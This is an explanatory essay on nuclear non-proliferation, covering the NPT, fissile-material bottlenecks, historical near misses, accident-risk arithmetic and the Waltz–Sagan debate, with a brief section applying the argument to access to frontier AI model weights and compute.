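# Nuclear non-proliferation as a model for AI: whether wider access to a destructive technology makes it more dangerous

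## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the argument drawn from it

Nuclear non-proliferation is the effort by governments to keep the number of states with nuclear weapons small. They use a treaty, inspections, export controls, pressure on allies and rivals and, occasionally, air strikes. Proliferation here means the spread of the weapon to new holders, rather than the growth of arsenals in states that already have it. A holder is any state, company, group or person able to decide whether to use the weapon. One argument for the policy is that more holders mean more accidents, more rash decisions and fewer people able to stop them. Critics object that it mainly protects the states that got the bomb first. People have recently made both arguments in disputes over who should have access to the most capable AI systems, but most of the evidence comes from the nuclear case.

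### Why the material is the bottleneck

A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction in which neutrons split atoms, releasing more neutrons that split more atoms. Weapon builders rely on two materials that can sustain this reaction fast enough to explode, highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and neither can simply be mined. Natural uranium contains only 0.72 percent of the useful isotope, uranium-235, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear security. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Weapon-grade uranium usually contains more than 90 percent uranium-235. Enrichment, the process of raising that share, is hard because the two isotopes are chemically identical, so a plant has to sort them by mass. In the centrifuge method, which the K=1 Project's *Nuclear Weapons 101* describes for lay readers, engineers turn the uranium into a gas and spin it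 very fast. The heavier atoms drift towards the wall and the lighter ones towards the middle, and the operators repeat the step through thousands of machines.

Plutonium requires different facilities. A reactor produces it when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant then extracts it chemically from the highly radioactive used fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out nuclear inspections, assumes that eight kilograms is enough for a first-generation bomb. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that an advanced programme could need as little as 3.5 kilograms.

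Designing a nuclear weapon is easier than obtaining the fissile material for it. In the 1960s the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American warheads, hired three newly qualified physicists with no weapons experience to see how far they could get. They had a credible design by 1967, according to Live Science's *Why It's So Hard to Make Nuclear Weapons*, but would still have needed uranium or plutonium. Fissile material could therefore be called an excludable input, one that the technology requires and that others can withhold. It also leaves traces that outsiders can count, and *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) bases its estimates of national arsenals partly on how much fissile material each state has probably made.

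The overlap between civilian and military nuclear technology shaped the whole treaty. Enrichment plants and reactors also serve power stations and hospitals, so a government can do most of the work needed to build a bomb through a programme that appears peaceful.

### The treaty

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not publicly acknowledge having them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), estimated that the world had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Russia and the United States own almost 86 percent of them.

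Only five of the nine states with nuclear weapons count as "nuclear-weapon states" under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970. Article IX limits the term to states that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which were the United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia now has), Britain, France and China. No other state can ever qualify. India tested a device in 1974 and has had an arsenal for decades, but it could join the treaty only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean disarming first. The wider term "nuclear-armed state" covers all nine.

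Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to any recipient, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. The ban on help does not cover help from one of the five to another. Under Article II, every other party promises not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them.

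Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting by which the IAEA tries to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states are not required to accept them on their own territory, but all parties must refuse to export fissile material, or the special equipment for producing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards.

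In return, the other states got Articles IV and VI. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to share equipment and knowledge for it. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on an early end to the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline, and governments have disagreed ever since about what it obliges the five to do. Any party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The treaty's original term was twenty-five years, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

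The IAEA is older than the treaty. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, traces it to a 1953 proposal by President Eisenhower and notes that he wanted to share civilian nuclear technology, hold back the spread of the bomb, and draw public attention away from the atom's military uses. The agency opened in 1957. Its inspectors have limited powers. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear security, explained in the magazine Asterisk in 2023 that under a basic agreement a state declares its materials and sites, and the inspectors examine what it has declared. Iraq ran a covert weapons programme under that system until the war of 1991 exposed it. The agency then drew up stricter rules, the Additional Protocol, which give inspectors wider and quicker access but apply only to the states that have accepted them, about 140 in 2023.

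According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the treaty has 191 parties. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined. South Sudan has no nuclear weapons and became a state only in 2011. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003, but the count of 191 still includes it. France and China were entitled to the treaty's privileged status for nuclear-weapon states from the start, but didn't join until 1992.

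### What forecasters expected

In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, sent President Kennedy a secret memorandum on which countries might get nuclear weapons next. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) reproduces its main findings. McNamara thought eight more states might acquire the weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Many others might follow as the cost fell by a factor of two to five. A month later Kennedy was more pessimistic in public (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). There were four nuclear powers then, and he feared there would be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He also said a future president might face as many as twenty-five.

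By the end of 1975, at most seven countries actually had nuclear weapons, if one counts India, which had carried out a single test. Of the eight countries on McNamara's list, China, Israel, India and South Africa eventually built weapons, while Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany did not. Pakistan and North Korea also built them, though neither was on his list. The number of countries with nuclear weapons has also fallen at times. South Africa dismantled its six bombs in 1989, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads left on their territory.

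The gap between Kennedy's twenty-five and today's nine cannot simply be credited to the treaty. Kennedy's numbers were a warning about what would happen if arms control failed, and he offered them in defence of a test ban that negotiators completed, in limited form, that July. His own intelligence agencies did not share the alarm. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), a joint estimate dated three months after the news conference, also named eight countries able to build an operational force within a decade, with Canada and Italy in place of Australia and South Africa. But the analysts believed that only China had begun a weapons programme and that Israel would probably try, and they expected no widespread proliferation in the next ten years. Their forecast, made five years before the treaty opened for signature, proved correct.

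They did better because they distinguished the ability to build a bomb from the decision to build one. The National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005) shows that an earlier estimate, from 1957, had treated a growing number of nuclear states as close to certain. Robichaud argues that decisions mattered more, because most governments that could have built the bomb weighed the advantages and disadvantages and declined. Security guarantees from the superpowers made a bomb less useful, while export controls, inspections and the threat of sanctions made pursuing one harder and riskier. It is hard to say how much of this to credit to the treaty, but the history shows that a very powerful weapon can stay in few hands for eighty years, which most forecasters around 1960 thought unlikely.

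### The argument in four premises

The treaty's preamble declares that proliferation would seriously increase the danger of nuclear war, and gives no reasons. Kennedy had supplied some in his television speech on the test ban. Kennedy (1963), in *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, asked his audience to imagine the weapons in the hands of countries "stable and unstable, responsible and irresponsible", and a bomb that fell on a city "by accident or design, by a madman or by an enemy". Set out in order, the reasoning runs:

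1. Every holder brings some chance of accidental use, that is, use that no authorised person chose on true information: a malfunction, a false alarm that someone acts on, an unauthorised launch.
2. Every holder brings some chance of unreasonable use, which means use that a person with proper authority orders rashly, from delusion or malice, or against the holder's own interests. Deterrence, the prevention of attack by the threat of unacceptable retaliation, does not cancel that chance.
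3. Wider access leaves fewer effective checks on each decision. Some checks are internal, such as an officer, a rule or a lock within the holder's own organisation that can stop a launch; others are external, such as retaliation, inspection or law.
4. Governments can limit access at acceptable cost.

So governments should keep the number of holders small.

If the first two premises are true, each new holder adds to the total danger unless its arrival makes the existing holders less dangerous by at least as much. The third implies that the danger per holder also rises, so the total grows faster than the number of holders. The fourth is a practical claim, and without it the other three would describe a problem that nobody could do much about.

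The CIA's 1963 intelligence estimate contains material for both sides. It predicted that the risk of unintentional or unauthorised detonation would grow with the number of nuclear-armed countries, and for more than statistical reasons. Safety devices are expensive and "temptingly easy to dispense with", even for a rich country, which gives a cause for the first premise. But the estimate also predicted that nuclear weapons would probably make regional enemies more prudent in handling a local quarrel, though it warned that the weapons would make any open conflict potentially more dangerous. If the added prudence prevents more wars than the added accidents cause, the conclusion fails even though the first premise is true. Much of the scholarly dispute is about that balance.

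The premises apply to every nuclear-armed state, old or new, so they give as much reason to worry about the United States and Russia as about a tenth such state. Someone who accepts them also has reason to want the number of nuclear-armed states to fall from nine to eight. In practice, non-proliferation policy has applied almost entirely to newcomers, and critics object to this.

Critics of the treaty complain that non-proliferation chiefly preserves an advantage. Five states fixed a date after which nobody else could gain their status. They kept the weapon, with the protection and standing it brings, and asked everyone else to renounce it and submit to inspection. Some governments made the same complaint at the time. When the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty in 1968, Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia opposed it and twenty-one states abstained, including India, Brazil and France,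 according to the roll call printed by the IAEA. Washington's own advisers had already made a practical version of this argument. The *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Office of the Historian and written by a panel President Johnson appointed, warned that other countries were unlikely to go without nuclear weapons indefinitely while the two superpowers continued their arms race.

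A critic of this kind can accept the first three premises but object to the fourth and to the conclusion. The fourth premise's phrase "acceptable cost" leaves open who bears the cost and who judges whether it is acceptable. The conclusion calls only for keeping the number small, though the premises would support reducing it to zero.

### The same argument applied to AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train it by running enormous quantities of data through specialised chips, which produces a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safety training. Some companies keep their weights secret and let customers use the model only through a website or a paid connection. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Compute means the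 chips and computing time needed to train and run a model. Robichaud considers compute the most likely counterpart to fissile material because large clusters of chips are costly and observers can locate them, though it is hard to tell from outside whether their owners are using them for good or harmful purposes.

Some people apply the argument to AI. They reason that each additional holder of a frontier model adds some chance of accident or misuse, and that controlling compute or weights could keep the number of holders small. They include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who according to Röhrlich cited the IAEA as a precedent before the US Senate in 2023. Opponents answer that such limits would mostly protect the companies and countries already ahead. India made a similar objection to the five nuclear-weapon states.

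## Accidental use: why more holders may mean more accidents

The first premise is that every holder of nuclear weapons adds some chance of accidental use. No accident has yet caused a nuclear explosion, so the case for it rests on near misses and a theory of why complicated organisations fail.

### Malfunction, false alarm and unauthorised launch

In a malfunction, a weapon or the machinery around it does something that nobody ordered. On 21 January 1968, an American B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire near Thule air base in Greenland. The plane crashed onto the sea ice, where the conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium. There was no nuclear explosion, which would have required those explosives to fire together in a precise pattern.

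In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Moscow, but officials there failed to pass the notice on. This led to a serious false warning of a missile attack, as the political scientist Scott Sagan (2001) recounts in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*.

An unauthorised launch is one that somebody with access to a weapon carries out without a valid order. Nobody has documented such a launch of a nuclear weapon, but during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana improvised a way to launch their Minuteman missiles immediately and independently, a serious breach of the safety rules. When investigators looked into it after the crisis, somebody altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out. Sagan tells the story in *More Will Be Worse* (2003), his opening chapter in a book-length debate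 with fellow political scientist Kenneth Waltz.

The number of holders does not affect all these failures in the same way. A country with no enemies could still accidentally drop a bomb, but it would have little reason to mistake a research rocket for an attack. A new holder increases the danger of false alarms most when it has a hostile neighbour.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will eventually produce serious accidents, however hard people try to prevent them. These technologies, such as nuclear power plants, petrochemical works and oil tankers, combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that the parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily understand, which produces failures nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means that steps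 follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so failures can spread before anyone can step in. In loosely coupled systems, people usually have time to contain small failures.

Other, more optimistic scholars thought an organisation could run a hazardous technology with almost no serious accidents if it installed backup devices, learned from its mistakes and trained its staff in a strict culture of safety. Sagan tested the two views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He regarded the United States as a hard test of the pessimistic view because it had a professional military under firm civilian control. If safety problems appeared there, he reasoned, they would probably be worse elsewhere.

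He found many of them in the Cuban missile crisis alone. When the alert began, Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. On 26 October, officers there launched the tenth over the Pacific because the test was already scheduled. They did not check with Washington. Nobody had considered that Soviet intelligence might learn of the warheads, see a missile leave the same base and mistake the test for an attack.

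The night before, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, had shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear. That set off the wrong alarm at an air base in Wisconsin, one indicating that war might have begun. Pilots ran to their aircraft, and an official had to drive onto the runway to stop them. On 28 October the North American Air Defense Command received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Somebody had put a training tape of a simulated attack into a live radar system, and the operators had taken it for a real one. They discovered the mistake only when no explosion occurred.

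Backup devices can themselves cause trouble, and the Thule bomber is Sagan's best example. The base at Thule had a radar to warn of Soviet missiles, and commanders worried that if they lost the link to it, they would not know whether the link had failed or the Soviet Union had bombed the base. They installed sensors to detect a nuclear explosion. Strategic Air Command wanted a further check, so it kept a B-52 from the airborne alert force, carrying hydrogen bombs, circling overhead to see whether the base was still there. Nobody at headquarters had imagined that the bomber might crash and one of its bombs might explode, which would have looked like proof of a Soviet attack. The plane that crashed in 1968 was on this duty. Civilian officials then cancelled the airborne alert, but Strategic Air Command kept planning to fly armed bombers over Thule in future crises.

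Sagan adds politics to Perrow's theory. The people inside an organisation want different things, and safety competes with budgets, careers and readiness for war. Leaders tend to blame accidents on the operators, since dismissing someone is easier than changing a procedure, so operators have good reason to hide what goes wrong. This would explain why the armed forces learned so little from 1962. According to Sagan, they did not change the relevant procedures after the incidents at Vandenberg, Malmstrom and Tampa, and commanders repeated many of the same operations in the nuclear alert of October 1973.

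Still, more would have had to go wrong for any of these incidents to start a war. Soviet intelligence would have had to notice the Vandenberg launch and misread it, and the Malmstrom crews would have had to use the power they had given themselves to launch missiles. Sagan's evidence establishes that dangerous errors were common even in a well-funded force, but it is weaker on how close any of them came to causing an explosion.

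### Why newer nuclear states might do worse

Waltz replies that new nuclear states have every incentive to look after their weapons. Sagan agrees that they have this incentive but doubts that organisations reliably act in their country's interest. He expects new nuclear states to have more trouble than the old ones.

More holders may mean more accidents partly because safety devices cost money. The CIA expected even rich countries to be tempted to skimp on them, and a poor state may go without them for a long time. United Nations inspectors who examined Iraq's bomb design after the 1991 war found that it packed in so much uranium that the weapon would always have been on the verge of going off, and one of them said a rifle bullet could have set it off.

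Secrecy makes this worse. A government that hides its programme from the world also hides it from critics, regulators and legislators at home who might ask about safety. It also usually cannot carry out the full-scale tests that engineers need to develop safe designs. South African engineers judged that their country's first device, which had never been tested, could not meet their safety and security standards. Oversight was poor even in India, a democracy, when Sagan wrote in 2001. The head of the nuclear regulator had lost his job after identifying safety problems at reactors, and the director of the main weapons laboratory appointed the board that was supposed to monitor him.

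New nuclear rivals also tend to be neighbors, which leaves them less time to check whether a warning is real. In the bomber era the superpowers had many hours. They had about thirty minutes once long-range missiles arrived in the 1960s, and less than ten after missile submarines began to patrol off their coasts in the 1970s. By then they had decades of practice. India and Pakistan have had very short warning times from the beginning. In May 1998, days before Pakistan's first nuclear tests, intelligence officers told the prime minister that Indian and Israeli aircraft were about to attack the test site. Pakistan put its forces on high alert and deployed missiles aimed at India, according to *Lessons for Proliferation Scholarship in South Asia* (Karl, 2001). No attack was coming. The officers may have misidentified a stray fighter or an Israeli cargo plane, or they may have invented the threat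 to push a hesitant prime minister into testing.

Sagan stresses military control most. He thinks officers tend to favour offensive plans and familiar routines, and that strong civilian supervision keeps those habits in check. Many new or would-be nuclear states lack such supervision. In Pakistan the army runs the nuclear programme, and Benazir Bhutto, prime minister in 1990, said it ordered the assembly of the country's first weapon that year without consulting her. Sagan also worries about the reliability of the people who handle the weapons. The United States screens them for drug use and mental illness, among other things, and each year has withdrawn clearance from 2.5 to 5 percent of those previously approved. Neither India nor Pakistan had a screening programme in 2001, though Pakistan has since set one up.

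These are reasons to fear particular kinds of holder. Concerns about poverty, secrecy and weak civilian control would hardly apply to a nuclear-armed Japan or Germany, which are rich and have firm civilian governments. Short warning times could affect rich states too, if they had nuclear-armed enemies nearby.

### The always/never dilemma

Every holder wants its weapons always to work when the proper authority orders their use and never to go off otherwise. Measures that serve one aim often weaken the other, a problem strategists call the always/never dilemma.

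Political scientist Peter Feaver has repeatedly drawn attention to the trade-off between preventing unauthorised use and ensuring that a country can retaliate. *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* (Knopf, 2002) sets out Feaver's reasoning. If a government guards against unauthorised use by letting only the leader release the weapons, an enemy may be able to prevent retaliation by killing the leader or cutting the lines of communication. Knowing this may tempt the enemy to strike first. The government can avoid that danger by authorising officers in advance to launch if they lose contact with the capital, but then more people can start a nuclear war, and some may do so by mistake. Both risks may be small, but no government can eliminate both.

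Governments hold back their nuclear forces with "negative controls", such as locks or rules requiring several people to act together, but they may have to remove these controls at some point in a crisis. Vipin Narang, who studies the arsenals of regional powers, describes the choice as when to do so. A government that keeps the controls in place until the central leadership gives the order has an "assertive" system.

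Deciding how to respond to a doubtful warning is harder for a state whose weapons are few and easy to hit. A large power with missile submarines at sea can wait to see whether the warning is real, because it will be able to retaliate later, but a small power may think it cannot wait. Strategists have long recognised this danger. The Institute for Security and Technology (2019) describes how a country that believes its arsenal is vulnerable may try to protect it in ways that lead to an accidental or unauthorised war.

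Iraq in 1991 is an example, although its weapons were chemical and biological. Saddam Hussein feared that a nuclear strike on Baghdad would leave nobody to give orders. *More Will Be Worse* describes how he gave officers of his Special Security Organization advance authority over twenty-five missiles with biological warheads and fifty chemical warheads. They were to fire at Israel if they believed a nuclear weapon had hit Baghdad, and losing all communications with the capital might have convinced them. On 28 January American aircraft bombed an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so large that the Soviet Union and Israel asked Washington whether it had used a nuclear weapon. The Iraqi officers could have mistaken the explosion for a nuclear strike.

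Feaver had little evidence when he first applied this reasoning to regional powers. According to *Rethinking Command and Control* (2015), the most recent nuclear event he could draw on in 1992 was India's single test of 1974. His argument is mainly logical and holds for old and new holders alike, though they differ in how vulnerable they feel.

### The arithmetic of more holders

Suppose that every holder has the same chance, p, of an accident in any one year. Suppose also that the accidents are independent, so that an accident in one country makes an accident in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that one holder gets through one year safely is 1 − p. With n holders over t years there are n × t of these "holder-years", and to find the chance that all of them pass safely one multiplies 1 − p by itself that many times. The chance of at least one accident is the remainder:

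1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

Nobody knows the value of p. If it were 0.1 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, there would be one accident per thousand holder-years on average. Nine holders over fifty years, or 450 holder-years, would have about a 36 percent chance of at least one accident. With twenty holders, the chance would be about 63 percent. The expected number of accidents rises in proportion to the number of holders, from 0.45 to 1, but the chance of at least one rises more slowly because some of the extra accidents would not be the first.

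In this formula, lowering each holder's risk does as much good as having fewer holders. Twenty holders with an annual risk of 0.045 percent each would together be no more dangerous than nine at 0.1 percent. The results also depend heavily on assumptions that are certainly false in detail. The table shows how the results over fifty years change when those assumptions do. All the risks in it are invented.

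| Assumption about annual risk | Nine holders | Twenty holders |
|---|---|---|
| Every holder has a risk of 0.1% | 36% | 63% |
| Two holders have 0.5%, all the others 0.01% | 42% | 45% |
| The first nine have 0.1%, the newcomers 0.5% | 36% | 96% |
| All start at 0.1%, and the risk halves every ten years | 12% | 25% |
| Every holder has 0.1%, but all accidents happen together | 5% | 5% |

Eleven careful newcomers add little to the risk of an accident if two large arsenals account for most of it, but an accident becomes nearly certain if the newcomers are five times as accident-prone as the old holders. Sagan and his critics disagree mainly about which of these cases is closer to the truth.

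All the figures fall if the holders learn, but Sagan's findings about 1962 and 1973 suggest that learning can be slow. A state that acquires the weapons late also has most of its learning still to do, unless the older holders share what they know. Sagan favours sharing some safety technology but warns that a government that believes its weapons are safe may keep more of them ready to fire.

The last row is an extreme case, in which the same cause strikes every holder in the same year. Extra holders would then not raise the chance of an accident, but any accident would be a disaster everywhere at once. The real world lies somewhere in between. A crisis between India and Pakistan raises the risk in both countries at the same time, and a false alarm in one can lead to an alert that frightens the other. A new holder can therefore change its neighbours' risk as well as adding its own, and the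 formula leaves this out. It could also reduce their risk. Sagan notes that other nuclear powers may step in to calm a crisis, but that a weaker state may take more risks if it expects them to.

### Are small arsenals safer?

Several scholars think Sagan has drawn the wrong lesson from the Cold War. Jordan Seng argued in 1997 that minor nuclear states have advantages in command and control, and Karl makes a similar argument. A poor state can afford only a small and simple arsenal, so it has fewer weapons to guard and move, and less machinery that can fail in unexpected ways. Even the lack of advanced warning systems may help, because it makes a launch on a false signal less likely. In Perrow's terms, such an arsenal is less complex, and if the government keeps it unassembled, it is also less tightly coupled.

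The evidence from South Asia gave this view some support. In January 2001 the American defence department reported that India probably kept its weapons as components and would need a few days to a week to assemble and deploy a few of them. Pakistan probably kept its weapons in components too. Its ruler, General Musharraf, said there was no nuclear button because the warheads and missiles were in different places. In India, at least three agencies were involved in assembling a warhead and supplying the launch codes. When the two countries fought a border war near Kargil in 1999, both made some of their nuclear forces readier for use, but Karl found no sign that this set off a dangerous chain of reactions. He concluded that the record tended to favour the optimists, though he thought it too short to settle the matter. He also conceded that India's atomic energy agency had a notoriously poor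 safety culture.

Most recorded nuclear accidents involved the largest arsenals. The Pentagon has acknowledged thirty-two serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, when the United States had many thousands of warheads and for years kept armed bombers in the air. This also suggests that the number of weapons, and how often people move them or keep them ready to fire, may matter more than the number of governments that own them. *Rethinking Command and Control* argues that the way a state deploys its weapons causes insecurity, and that proliferation in itself does not. But the comparison is imperfect, because the United States has published far more about its accidents than most other nuclear-armed states have, and it has handled the weapons for longer than any of them.

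Sagan responds that the structure of an arsenal affects the risk of accidents more than its size does. He agrees with his critics more than the debate suggests. He thinks keeping warheads apart from missiles is much safer, and he recommends that the United States and Russia do it too. But he doubts whether new nuclear states will keep doing it once they feel threatened. India has since sent a missile submarine on patrol, and a submarine meant to retaliate has to carry its warheads on board.

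On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a cruise missile, which flew about 124 kilometres through Pakistani airspace and came down near the town of Mian Channu. It had no warhead and killed nobody. Two days later India's defence ministry acknowledged the launch and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. An inquiry then found that officers had departed from standard procedures, and that August the government dismissed three of them from the air force. India had an earlier missile accident in January 2001, when a plant manager in Hyderabad accidentally touched the start button while showing a short-range missile to the country's defence secretary. The missile flew through the body of the programme's head of quality control, killing him.

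Neither weapon was nuclear, so these accidents are not direct evidence about how India looks after its warheads, which are under separate and stricter control. But the 2022 launch counts against the idea that a small nuclear arsenal makes a country safe from accidents. A government that sees a missile coming cannot tell what it carries, so even a conventional missile fired between nuclear-armed neighbours can cause a nuclear alarm. Pakistan did not retaliate in 2022, but the launch came at a quiet time. It would have been much harder to ignore during a crisis like that of 1999.

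### What near misses can prove

The absence of any accidental nuclear explosion since 1945 is less reassuring than it seems. Nuclear-armed states have held the bomb for a combined total of roughly 500 years, counting from the approximate date each one got it. Even if each holder had a 0.6 percent risk of such an accident every year, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in that time. At that level of risk, nine holders would have a 93 percent chance of at least one accident in the next fifty years. If the annual risk were 0.01 percent, which also fits the record, the chance would be about 4 percent. Eighty years of experience is not enough to determine which level of risk is right. Knopf also argues, without using these numbers, that the evidence cannot resolve the dispute because it concerns a rare event that nobody has yet observed.

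Near misses supply some of the missing information. A false alarm leads to a launch only if somebody acts on it. We know a fair amount about how often false alarms have occurred, but much less about how likely someone is to act on one, because nobody has yet launched a nuclear weapon in response. If there had been ten serious alarms and nobody had acted on any of them, the chance of someone acting on the next could be anywhere from close to zero to one in four, by the same one-in-twenty standard.

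People draw opposite conclusions from the same events. An optimist sees the Tampa alarm of 1962 as evidence that the system was cautious enough to survive a serious mistake at a very dangerous time, while Sagan sees a system that depended on luck. The details of each case help to decide which reading is better. If staff catch a false alarm by following a procedure, that is evidence that the procedure works, but in the Tampa case the operators learned that the alarm was false only when the city was not hit.

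Comparing countries by their near misses is harder still. The Malmstrom officers' superiors did not learn what the officers had done, and historians know of it only because the United States later opened many of its files. A state with no recorded near misses may have a safe arsenal or may just be secretive.

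## Unreasonable use and the case that deterrence prevents it

The second premise is about unreasonable use, where the weapon works properly and the order is genuine, but the leader giving it is rash, deluded or malicious, or acts against the holder's interests. Supporters of deterrence reply that fear of retaliation stops nearly every leader, even a bad one, from giving such an order. If they are right, new holders might even make the world safer.

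### What counts as unreasonable

A leader facing certain overthrow may have nothing left to lose. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, finds it easy to believe that Hitler, if he had had nuclear weapons in 1945, would have fired them at the advancing Allies whatever this did to Germany. Such an order would count as unreasonable, even if it made sense to a man who expected to die and wanted revenge, because the holder of the weapons would have been the German state, which still had millions of people to lose.

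A pre-emptive strike, which a state launches because it believes an enemy is about to attack, is harder to classify. If a faulty radar produced the belief, the strike is accidental use. If the reports were accurate but the leader jumped to the wrong conclusion, it is unreasonable use. If the leader weighed accurate reports carefully and still misjudged what the enemy intended, it is neither, though it would kill just as many people. The first two premises don't cover this third kind of strike, and more holders could make it more common because each government would have more potential attackers to misjudge.

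A country that has lost its cities gains nothing by destroying the attacker's, and may provoke more strikes on whatever it has left. Yet deterrence works only if the attacker thinks the country might retaliate. Waltz does not think this is a serious difficulty, because even a modest chance of losing several cities outweighs almost anything an attack could gain. He would also dispute the label "unreasonable", since he expects weak states to use nuclear weapons only if their survival is at stake, which he calls "responsible use".

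### Waltz's argument

Waltz was puzzled that people expected new nuclear states to use their weapons against one another when the old ones never had. He attributed the peace among the great powers since 1945 to nuclear weapons and the division of the world between two superpowers. He thought the weapons could spread without ending the superpowers' dominance.

Waltz argues that leaders find it hard to foresee how much they will lose in a conventional war, and that many wars begin because one side gets this wrong. Britain and France expected an easy victory over Russia in 1854, and in 1914 both France and Germany hoped to win. Sane leaders could choose to fight because they expected any defeat to be distant and the damage limited. With nuclear weapons, a leader needs to know only that several cities could be destroyed. It hardly matters whether the number is two or ten, so a poor reasoner will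 reach the same answer as a good one. He therefore says that peace does not require rational rulers, only rulers with an "aversion to running catastrophic risks".

Waltz then argues that a small nuclear force is enough to deter an attack. An attacker has to destroy every warhead, and no general can promise that. In 1962 the American air force was confident of destroying 90 percent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but would not guarantee the rest. A poor state could deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies, and let its enemies suspect that it had more. McNamara once thought that deterring the Soviet Union required the ability to kill at least a fifth of its population. Waltz considers such estimates absurdly high, and asks whether Libya would attack Israel's nuclear weapons if two surviving bombs might fall on Tripoli and Benghazi. If a few bombs are enough, neither side needs to match the other's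 arsenal, so they have no reason for an arms race.

The defender is also more determined, because a country usually cares more about keeping its own territory than an attacker cares about taking it. But this applies only to land that clearly belongs to the defender, and Waltz concedes that nuclear threats do not protect disputed territory.

Critics in 1981 often named Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya as rulers too irrational to trust with a bomb. Waltz replies that both became cautious when they faced punishment. Amin stopped goading Britain once it seemed British troops might come, and Qaddafi accepted mediation after Libya and Egypt raided each other in 1977. Waltz also thinks nuclear weapons would have deterred Hitler in 1939, when his calculations were still realistic. These examples are weaker than they look, because all three men still had a country to lose. If a ruler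 has already lost everything, Waltz relies on subordinates to disobey, as Hitler's did when he apparently ordered the use of gas in early 1945. He also expects that no enemy would push a nuclear-armed state to total defeat.

He preferred the gradual spread of nuclear weapons to both rapid spread and none. Seven countries had acquired them in 35 years, counting India and Israel, and he thought this slow pace fortunate because it gave each government time to learn the limits that the weapons impose. He advised Washington to oppose some nuclear programmes and quietly accept others. He expected the least stable governments to drop out by themselves, since a bomb takes years of steady work and their leaders are busy surviving from day to day.

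### Objections from Sagan and Trachtenberg

Sagan extends his doubts about military organisations from accidents to deliberate war. A president may understand how destructive nuclear war would be, but the armed forces draw up the options. Sagan is especially worried about preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival before the rival grows stronger. Waltz thinks that even a rudimentary arsenal is enough to discourage such an attack. *More Will Be Worse* documents how American officers kept proposing preventive war for years after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining, the air force chief, warned that unless the United States acted, its survival would soon depend on the whims of "proven barbarians". Eisenhower refused, partly because victory would leave the land from the Elbe to Vladivostok devastated and starving, and somebody would have to govern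 it. The American joint chiefs later favoured striking China's nuclear sites, and the Soviet military prepared to do the same in 1969, but political leaders rejected both plans.

India may have come closer. In the winter of 1986–87 its army held an exercise called Brasstacks near the Pakistani border, with about 250,000 troops and 1,500 tanks. Sagan argues that the army chief, General Sundarji, hoped to provoke a response that would give India an excuse to destroy Pakistan's nuclear programme. The prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, discussed an attack with Sundarji and a few officials in January 1987 before deciding against it. The evidence for Sundarji's motive comes from one of his associates and from the memoirs of another general, and other scholars think Pakistan simply misread a provocative exercise.

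Sagan also questions whether a new nuclear state can easily hide its weapons. Pakistani engineers gave away the location of missiles at Sargodha by building roads with unusually wide turns, as Soviet engineers had done before them. In the 1950s the leaders of the American navy resisted missile submarines because they preferred more traditional ships, although the submarines became the hardest part of the arsenal to destroy. Waltz can answer that an enemy who finds some missiles cannot be sure of having found them all. None of these episodes ended in an attack, which also supports Waltz's view. Sagan attributes the restraint largely to civilian leaders who overruled their generals, and some new nuclear states may not have such leaders.

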